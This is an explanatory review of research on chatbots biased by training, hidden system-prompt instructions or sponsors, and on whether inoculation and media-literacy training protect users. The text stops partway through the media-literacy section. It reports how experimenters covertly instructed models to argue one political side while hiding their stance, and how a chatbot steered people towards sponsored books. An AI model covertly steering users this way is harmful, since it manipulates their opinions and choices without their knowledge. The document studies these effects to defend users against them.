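# Inoculation, media literacy and AI literacy as protection against biased chatbots

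## Biased chatbots and how their influence is measured

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with its user. Today's chatbots run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. A biased chatbot favours one side of a question in its replies. The bias may come from the model's training, hidden instructions or a commercial aim. A reply can be biased even if every statement in it is true.

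Psychologists and teachers developed two kinds of training against older forms of slanted communication, such as propaganda and partisan news. Inoculation prepares people to resist persuasion by warning them of it and showing them a weakened example and its refutation. Media literacy training teaches people to find, judge and interpret media messages, including who made them and why. No known study has tested whether a full course of either kind protects users of a biased chatbot. The direct evidence comes from experiments with shorter warnings, lessons and live aids. It is also unclear how much AI literacy people would need. AI literacy means knowing enough about how companies build, instruct and deploy AI systems to use and judge them.

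### An experiment with Democrats and Republicans

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans online, 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans. Each participant was randomly assigned to talk with a liberal-leaning, conservative-leaning or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Participants knew they were talking with an AI language model but had not been told that it might be biased.

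The researchers made the slanted versions using only a short instruction, which they sent to the model with every message from the participant. For the conservative version, they told the model to respond as a "radical right US Republican", to support or oppose the topic accordingly, and to avoid words such as "Republican" or "conservative". The liberal version had a mirror-image instruction. As a check, the researchers gave all three versions the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places answers on an economic and a social axis. The neutral version took no stance on 76% of the items, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one.

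In the first task, which was about opinions, each participant rated two statements on little-known political topics, exchanged three to twenty messages with the chatbot about each, and then rated the statements again. One topic was usually favoured by conservatives, either covenant marriage (which restricts the grounds for divorce) or a unilateral foreign policy, and the other was usually favoured by liberals, either the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against wildlife trafficking) or zoning for apartment buildings.

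On the conservative topics, the liberal version lowered Democrats' support for the proposal compared with the neutral version, and the conservative version raised it. The liberal version also lowered Republicans' support, but the conservative version did not raise it, probably because Republicans already agreed with the proposal. On the liberal topics, the conservative version lowered support in both parties, and these were the largest effects in the task. The liberal version raised support no more than the neutral version, which had already moved both parties towards support and left little room for more.

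In one transcript, a Republican began by agreeing that laws should expand apartment zoning, and asked the conservative version of the chatbot what the term meant. Its first answers were plain explanations, which the participant took as a reason to support the laws. The chatbot then said that opponents worried about overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. When the participant suggested that expensive apartments might cause fewer problems, it replied that the same concerns applied. The participant thanked it for points they had not considered and ended at "strongly disagree". Real opponents make these arguments, but the chatbot was slanted in which arguments it raised and how often.

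In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final one. Democrats who used the conservative version cut schools' share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 and for safety by 3.0. Republicans who used the liberal version raised the share for schools by an average of 5.0 points and for welfare by 3.4, and cut safety's by 6.6 and veterans' by 1.8. Some of these changes would have happened with any chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the changes for schools and veterans were statistically clear among these Democrats, as were the changes for schools and safety among these Republicans. The other changes were borderline or weaker.

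The researchers also used a newer model, GPT-4, to label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations. All three versions relied on largely the same techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority. They differed in framing, meaning which aspects of the issue they emphasized. The conservative version emphasized security and citizens' safety, while the liberal one emphasized fairness. A reader looking for crude propaganda tricks would find about as many in the neutral version as in the slanted ones.

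### Noticing the bias and knowing about AI

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the AI had seemed biased. Of the people who had talked with a slanted version, 54% said it likely or definitely had. About 15% of those who had talked with the neutral version said the same, according to the counts in the appendix. The researchers found no significant difference between people who noticed the slant and people who missed it in how far their responses shifted.

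They also asked participants how much they knew about AI compared with the general public. Self-reported AI knowledge was associated with a significantly different shift among Democrats on the conservative topics, which the researchers interpreted as a weaker effect of the bias. Two of the eight comparisons in the budget task came close to significance, and the other comparisons showed no significant difference.

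Only the chatbot was randomly assigned, so the results do not establish that awareness of bias is useless or that AI education works. Awareness came after the conversation and partly as a result of it. Someone the chatbot persuaded may see less bias in it for that reason, and someone who happened to get blunter replies may both notice more bias and change their views differently. People had their AI knowledge beforehand, but those who claimed it differed from the rest in other ways. Among Democrats they were younger (34 on average, against 40), and among Republicans they were more often men and had more education. Any of these differences could explain the result. The groups were also small, with 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans who rated their knowledge above average.

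Another problem is that the published tables give one coefficient for noticing bias and one for AI knowledge, each covering all three versions of the chatbot together. The two slanted versions shifted opinions in opposite directions. If noticing the slant weakened both shifts, the changes would partly cancel out in a single coefficient, and the result would look like no effect. The coefficient for knowledge appears to mean that knowledgeable Democrats shifted further against the conservative topics, averaged over all three versions, which does not show that they resisted whichever version they had. To show resistance, the analysis would need a term for the combination of knowledge and version, and the tables contain none.

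Fisher and colleagues call their result on AI knowledge "hypothesis-generating", and other evidence does not strengthen it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found limited support for the idea that AI literacy reduces manipulation. They also cite research in which people who know about AI, or use it often, were as likely as others to be deceived. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive a lesson on AI or no lesson.

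### Where the bias comes from

Fisher and colleagues deliberately gave their chatbots a slant, but a model can also acquire one in training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer uses example answers and feedback on the model's replies to turn it into an assistant.

Researchers disagree on whether pre-training or post-training matters more to a model's bias. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances of open-source models on eight policy issues with the stances in their training data, and reported a very strong correlation of 0.88. The pre-training data also contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned material as the post-training data. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven models from laboratories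 in the United States, France and China before and after post-training, and traced their geopolitical bias to post-training. The language of the question could then amplify that bias. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns policy issues and the second concerns attitudes to countries. Eight issues are also too few to give much confidence in the correlation.

The slant a chatbot acquires in training can shift readers' opinions even when nobody asks for it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was prompted with a liberal framing, a conservative framing or no political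 instruction. All the summaries were factually accurate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), opinions on related issues averaged 3.47 among Wikipedia readers, 3.57 among readers of the default AI summaries, 3.67 among readers of the liberal ones and 3.36 among readers of the conservative ones.

The default effect is small, and it was not detectable within any one group of readers (liberal, moderate or conservative). It is also relative to Wikipedia, which is not necessarily neutral. Still, it was about half as large as the effect of deliberate liberal framing.

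The second source of bias is an instruction to persuade. Companies that deploy a model usually give it a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally does not see. One paragraph in this prompt can change how the chatbot treats a topic in every conversation. Shu and colleagues mention Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change in its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. That case was easy to spot, but the instructions in Fisher's experiment were designed to go unnoticed.

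The third source of bias is a hidden commercial aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about the rate expected by chance. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. Only 22.3% of this chatbot group reported any sense of being steered.

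One product can combine these sources of bias, but the difference between them matters to a user who wants to defend against them. Media-literacy teaching trains people to ask who made a message and why. Those questions have answers when the bias comes from a system prompt or a sponsor, although the user may have no way to find them. If the bias comes from training, there may be nobody who intended it.

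### Persuasion and manipulation

Not all chatbot influence is a harm that people need protection from. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to bypass that process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In rational persuasion, the persuader has transparent goals, respects the other person's autonomy and succeeds only if the evidence survives scrutiny, whereas a manipulator deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy.

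Biased chatbots do not fit neatly into this division. The conservative version in the zoning conversation gave reasons that its user could inspect, which sounds like persuasion, but it hid its goal, which is a mark of manipulation. A model with a slant from training may give its user a one-sided account without anyone deliberately hiding anything. Bengio and colleagues note that manipulation is hard to define, which makes it hard to monitor chatbots for it, and that measures against it would probably also restrict useful educational and emotional applications. Teaching users to resist chatbots is therefore a poor goal, because a person who changes their mind for good reasons has not been harmed.

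### The standard experiment

Most studies of persuasive chatbots share one design. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used it at large scale in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. A participant first rates a policy proposal on three items, each from 0 to 100, and the average is their initial attitude score. The software then randomly assigns the participant to a conversation. In the treatment groups, the conversation partner argues for the proposal. In the control group, an AI chats about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards, the participant rates the proposal on the same three items.

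Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including age, party and knowledge of AI, so a later difference between them must come from the conversation or from luck. People rarely give identical answers twice, and the control group shows how much their answers change without persuasion. If attitudes rise by 12 points among people who talked with the persuader and by 1 point in the control group, the effect is 11 points. Researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression that predicts the attitude afterwards from the attitude before, the issue and the group, which removes some of the noise.

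Different studies use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effect expressed this way is called Cohen's d. If attitudes on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a 10-point effect has a d of 0.4. In the experiment with historical summaries, the default AI text moved opinion by 0.1 on the five-point scale. Shu and colleagues report a d of 0.14 for this effect, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. A drawback of this measure is that the same movement looks larger in a group with similar opinions than in a divided one.

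### How persuasive current models are

In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models and humans try to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional charity canvassers. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

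In the first two experiments, the AI moved attitudes by about 13.9 points more than the control conversation. The debaters fell 6.0 points short of that, although they had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. After coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind. In a third experiment, the professional canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the AI.

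The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It normally wrote messages of almost 300 words and replied within a second. When the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's views shifted, while accuracy seemed to matter little.

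A fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. People who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though only £1 was at stake.

How long such effects last is less settled. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor the effect on a new donation was still detectable. Because some of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, it is unlikely that people had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The remaining effect was small, and it followed a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. A regular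 user of a biased chatbot would have many such conversations, which is closer to the eight-week field experiment discussed in the section on trust built up in conversation.

Earlier models seemed less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on 10,417 people and found them about as persuasive as campaign advertisements and a longer advocacy video. In one of the two experiments, the chatbot moved support for an immigration policy by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of that shift remained after five weeks. Better models probably explain part of the contrast with the 2026 study. But that study compared chatbots with strangers typing in a chat window rather than with polished videos, so the two results don't show directly how much models have improved.

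Chen and colleagues also distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. A voter must do the first before the second, but laboratory studies combine the two steps by paying people to receive the message. This is Simon's main reason for calm, since attention is hard to win and laboratory results may overstate the effects outside. The argument is strong for a campaign that has to draw voters into a chat, but weaker for a slanted assistant that people already consult. In Fisher and colleagues' opinion task, four out of five participants began by asking what the topic was, much as they would ask a search engine.

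### Measuring protection

To test a warning or a lesson, researchers also randomly assign people to receive it or not before they talk to the persuasive chatbot. They often report the result as a percent reduction in the average shift, relative to the shift without the intervention. If a chatbot moves unprepared people by 10 points and prepared people by 6, the reduction is 4 points, or 40%.

A percentage reduction in a chatbot's influence doesn't show how large the original shift was. A fall from 1 point to 0.6 is a 40% reduction, but it would be hard to tell from noise in a study of ordinary size. The percentage also doesn't show whether people became better at judging content or only harder to persuade. To tell the difference, researchers need to measure discernment, meaning whether people resist misleading content more than accurate content.

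In another invented case, one chatbot argues for a proposal with misleading claims, and a second argues for it with accurate and balanced ones. Each moves people who have had no preparation by 10 points.

| | Shift from the misleading chatbot | Shift from the accurate chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 10 points | 10 points |
| Lesson A | 6 points | 6 points |
| Lesson B | 6 points | 9 points |

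Both lessons reduce the misleading chatbot's influence by 40%, so they would look equally effective in a study that tested only that chatbot. But lesson A reduces the influence of good information just as much, which means it has taught general doubt, whereas lesson B has taught discernment. This comparison is harder to set up with a biased chatbot than in this example, because its replies can mislead by omission even when every claim in them is accurate.

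Without training, people seem to have little ability to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt the chatbot had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

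## Inoculation: how it works and how well it protects

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s to explain why people sometimes give up firmly held beliefs as soon as they hear a good argument against them. He assumed that people tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs, which keeps the beliefs strong but gives people no practice in defending them. McGuire proposed exposing people in advance to weakened versions of the opposing arguments, so that they would start defending their beliefs without being persuaded to give them up. He compared this to giving a weakened virus to someone who has grown up in a germ-free environment.

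### McGuire's experiment with health beliefs

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested the idea on 168 students at the University of Illinois. He chose four "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone argues about them. Two of them were that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal and see a doctor at least once a year. The students underlined the main point in each paragraph of several short essays, thinking they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking.

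Some essays defended a truism, either by giving two reasons for it (a supportive defence) or by naming two arguments against it and rebutting them (a refutational defence). One refutational essay on yearly medical check-ups rebutted the claims that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization in medicine. Other essays attacked the truism with two detailed arguments. Some attacks used the arguments that the student had just seen rebutted, while others used new ones, such as the claims that check-ups encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment.

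Finally, the students rated their agreement with each truism on a 15-point scale. Those who had read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.44. The table gives the averages for students who read a defence and then an attack.

| Defence read before the attack | Attack with the rebutted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | (no arguments rebutted) | 10.54 |
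| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

An attack on an undefended belief lowered it by 2.50 points. After a refutational defence, an attack using the arguments already refuted lowered it by only 0.28 points, or 89% less. The same defence did not protect against new arguments. The supportive defence alone had no statistically clear protective effect, but it helped when combined with the refutational one. New arguments lowered belief only about half as much among students who had read both kinds of essay as among students with no defence.

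The supportive essay was also the only defence that clearly strengthened the belief before any attack, raising it to an average of 13.48. A lesson can therefore make people feel surer of their views without making those views any harder to change. McGuire concluded that a defence's immediate effect is a poor guide to the protection it gives. This is a reason to distrust any training that researchers have judged only by how confident people feel afterwards.

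In two earlier studies, McGuire and a colleague had found that refuting some arguments did protect people against others, but there the attack came two days or a week after the defence, whereas here it followed at once. McGuire argued that a rebuttal discredits the arguments it deals with and also alerts people that their belief is open to attack, so that they start looking for reasons to support it. Finding those reasons takes time, because people have never needed them before. The combined defence supplied them immediately, which would explain why it worked against new arguments without a delay.

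### The steps of an inoculation

Later researchers turned this explanation into a standard procedure that begins with threat, which in this theory means realizing that one's view is open to attack. According to *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023), an inoculation can create threat openly, by warning people that someone will try to change their mind, or implicitly, by confronting them with an objection they did not expect. Threat is supposed to motivate people to defend the belief.

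The next step is to present a weakened dose, which is a short or weak version of an opposing argument, and then refute it. For example, a student who believes in yearly check-ups reads that some people worry about overcrowded clinics, and then reads why that worry is mistaken. The dose has to be strong enough for people to take it seriously. If it is too strong, or the refutation is poor, the inoculation may persuade people to abandon the belief.

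In the last step, an inoculated person who meets a full-strength attack is supposed to answer it mentally with their own arguments, which psychologists call counterarguing. This could explain how protection spreads to arguments the inoculation never mentioned, and even to other topics. In *Examining the Blanket of Protection Conferred by Inoculation (2016)*, inoculated participants changed their attitudes less than a control group on two of three topics their inoculation had not covered. They also felt more threat and argued back more, and arguing back seemed to be the main reason for the protection.

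The evidence that threat matters is weaker. In 2010 the communication researchers Banas and Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threat. This is a problem for the theory, which holds that threat motivates people to build resistance. Either threat matters less than McGuire thought, or researchers' questionnaires measure it poorly.

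### Replications, political attacks and decay

Fransen and colleagues ran the first direct replication of the original inoculation experiment, with 679 students in the Netherlands. The students read an inoculation essay, a supportive essay or nothing, and rated their belief in two truisms, one about antibiotics and one about investing in education. Two to seven days later, they read a strong attack on each truism and rated their belief again. On the same 15-point scale, belief fell by 2.22 points in the group that had read nothing, by 2.40 in the supportive group and by 1.40 in the inoculated group. Inoculation reduced the drop by 37% compared with no treatment.

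On education, inoculation cut the fall from 3.04 points to 1.74, but on antibiotics the difference between inoculation and no treatment was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also had trouble finding truisms. In a pilot test, none of the original beliefs still reached the required average of 13, and the main study excluded 188 people because they doubted one or both of the beliefs it used. Few beliefs may now be as sheltered from challenge as the ones McGuire used.

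McGuire suspected that his results would not fully carry over to controversial beliefs. This matters for politics, where most people know that others disagree with them. People who already know that their view is under attack need less prompting to defend it, so supportive arguments might help them more than they helped his students.

An inoculation message may work even if it doesn't address the exact attack that follows. During the 1988 US presidential campaign, when Republicans were calling the Democratic candidate soft on crime, the communication researcher Michael Pfau and colleagues tested two kinds of inoculation message. One answered the charge directly, and the other set out the candidate's wider platform and goals. They worked about equally well. Banas and Rains likewise found, in their meta-analysis of 54 tests, that refuting the arguments used in the attack was no more effective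 than refuting different ones. The average effect in the meta-analysis, as Fransen and colleagues report it, converts to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.4 compared with no treatment and 0.2 compared with supportive messages.

Fransen and colleagues point out that many inoculation studies, including some of Pfau's, measured beliefs only after the attack. The inoculation message is itself an argument for one side, so it may simply have raised people's support for that side before the attack, without making them more resistant. To establish resistance, researchers also need to measure beliefs between the inoculation and the attack.

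Protection also fades. McGuire expected it to grow for a while, as people found supporting arguments, and then to decline as they lost motivation. Banas and Rains instead found that resistance was about the same immediately and after a moderate delay, and that it declined after about two weeks. *The Table of Media Bias Elements (2026)*, a classification of bias and propaganda techniques, cites work by Maertens and colleagues that links the decline to fading memory of the intervention. In five experiments with more than 11,000 people, Maertens and colleagues found that inoculation by text or video could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. Short boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson strengthened the fading protection. Someone who consults a chatbot every day for months would presumably need such reminders too.

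### From refuting arguments to teaching techniques

McGuire's inoculations were issue-based, meaning that each defended one belief by rebutting arguments against it. Since the late 2010s, misinformation researchers have mostly used technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognize a method of manipulation whatever the topic. Prebunking usually means this, although it can also mean refuting a specific false claim in advance. A technique-based lesson might warn people about false dilemmas, show them a harmless example in which someone presents two options as the only ones, and explain what is wrong with it.

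Inoculation can also be passive, where people read or watch a refutation someone else has prepared, or active, where they do some of the work themselves. McGuire had students write their own rebuttals, and modern designers have built games or used chatbots to deliver the lesson. In the best-known game, Bad News, players act as misinformation producers and learn the tricks by using them. In early tests, people rated tweets that used those tricks as less reliable after playing than before.

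Short videos reach far more people than a game. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), covering emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six randomized experiments with about 6,500 people, viewers became better at recognizing the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The researchers then ran videos as YouTube advertisements, which people had not chosen to watch, and asked a sample of users one question about a manipulative technique. Those who had seen a video were slightly more likely to recognize the technique, by about 5 percentage points.

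Fransen and colleagues doubt that technique-based lessons are inoculation in McGuire's sense. McGuire's method strengthened a belief that people already held by making them think about why they held it. Technique-based lessons train people to spot manipulation in a message without addressing their beliefs. Fransen and colleagues argue that someone can know a message is misleading and still be influenced by it.

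The newer, technique-based approach has an advantage, however, because it is at least meant to target something wrong with the message. A method that strengthens existing beliefs does so whether they are true or false, and it would make people resist a good argument as firmly as a bad one. McGuire knew that he had tested how well people defended their beliefs, not whether those beliefs were accurate. After the experiment he told his students that he had written all the essays as propaganda, without necessarily following the evidence. Whether a technique-based lesson succeeds depends on how people treat sound messages.

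### Better judgement or more doubt

Early studies of inoculation games mostly reported how much misinformation players identified or how unreliable they thought it was. Neither measure separates discernment from general doubt. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, does. It uses the hit rate, here the share of false items that a person calls false, and the false-alarm rate, the share of true items that they also call false. A common measure of discrimination is

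d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose that before a lesson, people call 60% of false headlines and 30% of true headlines false. Their d′ is about 0.78. If the lesson raises the figures to 70% and 40%, people catch more misinformation, but d′ is still 0.78. They have only become more willing to call things false, a change that researchers describe as response bias. If the figures instead become 70% and 30%, d′ rises to about 1.05, and people have become better judges.

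In 2023 the psychologists Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this kind of analysis to data from earlier studies of two similar games, Bad News and Go Viral!, and found that the games made players more sceptical of all news without improving their ability to tell true news from false. Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation* that a separate team led by Emma Hoes collected new data in 2024 and found the same pattern. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* also tested Bad News on its own participants. Players became more inclined to call tweets false, with little if any improvement in telling true tweets from false ones.

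Proponents of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made people more sceptical or more credulous overall.

Stafford finds this reply impressive but not decisive, because all the data came from one extended research group. If the group's examples of misinformation carry clear but unrealistic signs of being false, all 33 experiments share that flaw, and adding more of them does not help. The independent studies used other materials and found that inoculation mainly increased scepticism. The size of the meta-analysis makes it hard to argue that inoculation never improves discernment. Researchers still dispute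 how far the improvement extends to ordinary misinformation, where the signs are less obvious.

Other studies found modest gains. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a systematic review, combined 12 comparisons and found an average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations in telling credible from non-credible content, but no reliable reduction in people's intention to share misinformation. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reported an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations for an inoculation that focused on accuracy. Participants became only slightly better at identifying false statements in favour of delaying climate action. Their judgement of true statements did not get meaningfully worse, so the inoculation seems not to have made them more doubtful in general.

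### Recognizing a technique and judging the truth

Another problem with technique-based lessons is that honest people use many of the same techniques. A charity may describe a real famine in emotional language, and a doctor may cite authority in favour of a vaccine that works. Learning to spot emotional language teaches people about style, which is only loosely related to whether a claim is true.

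*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants that tested inoculation against emotional manipulation. The participants became better at identifying manipulative language, but they became better at telling true content from false only when the researchers combined the inoculation with an accuracy prompt, a brief reminder to consider whether a claim is true. The prompt may have reminded people to use what they had learned about manipulative language to judge whether the content was true.

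In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, in 51 languages. They sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and emotional appeals were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of the claims. The researchers used these results to write a briefing on how common each strategy is and which ones tend to occur together. The full version included a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

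They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to receive the full briefing, the briefing without the reminder, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt or nothing. People who received either version of the briefing also practised on three claims and got feedback. Participants rated how believable they found 7 true and 13 false claims, on a scale from 1 to 7. A language model had written all the false claims, so this experiment resembles chatbot use more closely than most tests of inoculation do, although participants read isolated claims and had no conversation.

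In the main result, the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims was only 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with no intervention, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was larger on claims about unfamiliar topics, at 0.42 points, and statistically clear, though the plausible range ran from almost zero to 0.80. There was practically no gain on familiar topics. Belief in the true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the briefing did not make people more cynical. The accuracy prompt alone had no detectable effect, so it is doubtful that adding a prompt would reliably make an ineffective lesson work.

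The gain on unfamiliar topics is the most relevant result for biased chatbots, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. But few participants seem to have applied the lesson consciously. When explaining their ratings of false claims, participants who had received the full briefing named one of the strategies in 4.1% of cases, compared with 1.3% of cases for those who had received no briefing.

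Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models judging claims. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the strategies without the reminder, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims shrank from 0.88 points to 0.44, because it rated the true claims lower. With the reminder, the gap widened to 1.96. The human participants did not believe true claims less without the reminder, so leaving it out may be riskier for a model that follows its briefing literally.

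### Avoiding misinformation and resisting it

In most of the studies of games and videos, people rated headlines, posts or claims. These studies did not measure whether a misleading message changed what people believed about its subject, the change that matters most with a biased chatbot. Chun, Durbin and colleagues measured both in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources, but fails to neutralize misinformation*.

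Researchers randomly assigned half of 3,007 Americans, balanced by party, to read an inoculation against "fake experts", people who seem knowledgeable about a subject but have no real expertise in it. The text explained how the tobacco industry had used such people to dispute the risks of smoking, and warned that others were using them to mislead the public about climate change and genetically modified food. It combined this lesson about a technique with facts about the scientific consensus. The other half read about an airline. Participants then judged headlines about climate change and genetically modified food, some quoting real experts and some quoting fake ones. Finally, some participants read a misleading article, a petition in which supposed experts rejected the consensus on one of these two topics.

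The inoculation made people less likely to click on or believe headlines that quoted fake experts, but it did not make them consistently more likely to choose or believe headlines that quoted real ones. It also made beliefs about climate change more accurate, but not beliefs about modified food. There was no evidence that it offset the harm done by the misleading articles, which reduced accuracy about as much among people who had read the inoculation as among people who had not.

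These results are compatible. The text told readers what climate scientists agree on, which could have made their beliefs more accurate whether or not they also read a misleading article. The experiment did not find that the text helped them resist the article. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because 92.8% of the inoculated participants could later name the fake-expert tactic from the text. However, the researchers did not ask whether participants had recognized the tactic in the article itself.

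Earlier results on the same tactic were mixed. Chun and colleagues based their design on a 2017 study by Cook and colleagues, in which inoculation reduced the influence of climate misinformation on strong supporters of free markets, the people most inclined to accept the misinformation. A replication in Germany found no effect except a small one among some free-market supporters. One possible reason is that climate change divides Germans less, so many participants may already have held accurate beliefs, leaving little room for improvement.

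### What a transfer to chatbots assumes

The case for inoculating people against biased chatbots is an inference, because it has not been tested directly. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation (2026)* applies inoculation theory to AI literacy and argues that people need to experience AI's failures because knowing about them is not enough. A weakened dose might be a short conversation with a slanted chatbot, followed by an explanation of how it steered the user. The proposal is plausible, but the argument for it is conceptual and rests on three premises that research on essays, headlines and videos cannot settle.

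One premise of inoculation is that teachers can foresee the attack. McGuire could, because he wrote both the attacks and the defences. A chatbot's user chooses the topic, and the chatbot can make dozens of claims in one conversation, about 37 on average in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Nobody can refute all of those in advance. Evidence that protection spreads to new arguments makes this less of an obstacle, but it comes from people who already held the belief under attack. Many of Fisher and colleagues' participants had no real opinion on the Lacey Act or covenant marriage before they asked the chatbot about it, so in McGuire's terms they had nothing to defend. An issue-based inoculation would suit a voter with settled views on immigration better than someone asking what a zoning law is.

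McGuire also limited his conclusions to one kind of attack, an authoritative-sounding text that people had to read. He thought it would be risky to apply them when people chose to listen, or when the attack came from friends or from an authority in the room. His caution applies to chatbots because people choose to consult them and chatbots answer them directly.

Technique-based inoculation does not require predicting topics, but users must be able to recognize the tactics. Videos and games teach signs visible in a single message, such as scapegoating or a false dilemma. Because Fisher and colleagues' slanted and neutral chatbots used largely the same techniques, a user who had learned to detect appeals to values and authority would have flagged both about equally often. In signal detection terms, the hit rate would be close to the false-alarm rate, and d′ would be near zero. A lesson could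 instead teach people to look for one-sided selection, but an omission is hard to notice without knowing what a fuller answer would contain.

The remaining premise is that people who recognize manipulation will resist it. The five studies of emotional manipulation and the experiment by Chun and colleagues, which all used static messages, count against assuming this. Participants in the Chun experiment could at least protect themselves by not clicking on a suspicious headline. Chatbot users have no similar option except to stop asking the chatbot questions.

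A warning can also change people's behavior without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found this when they tested a tool that watches a conversation with a chatbot for manipulation. One form of warning made participants follow fewer of the chatbot's steered recommendations. The section on lessons and live help describes the experiment in full.

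## Media-literacy training: what it teaches and what it changes

Media literacy consists of habits for judging messages on any topic. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes it from digital literacy, the skills people need to carry out tasks online. A person who is skilled with a phone may still mistake an advertisement for a news report.

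Inoculation prepares people to resist a particular argument or technique that a teacher can describe in advance. Media-literacy teachers instead give people questions to ask about any message, such as who pays for a website. A student can ask that about a page on vaccines or a page on pensions, and the answer may increase their trust in the page. In practice the two kinds of training overlap, because many media-literacy courses also cover common manipulation techniques.

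### The habits that courses teach

Hobbs and Frost (2003) studied American 11th-graders who had media-literacy lessons in their English course for a year. *Winning the war on state-sponsored propaganda* (Murrock, Amulya and colleagues, 2018) lists the six skills tested. Students had to recognize how a message is constructed, its point of view, its purpose, its intended audience and what it omits, and to compare messages from different kinds of news programme. The 11th-graders improved more than a similar group of students on every skill except identifying the audience. The gain in recognizing omissions is encouraging for users of biased chatbots, but it took a year of lessons.

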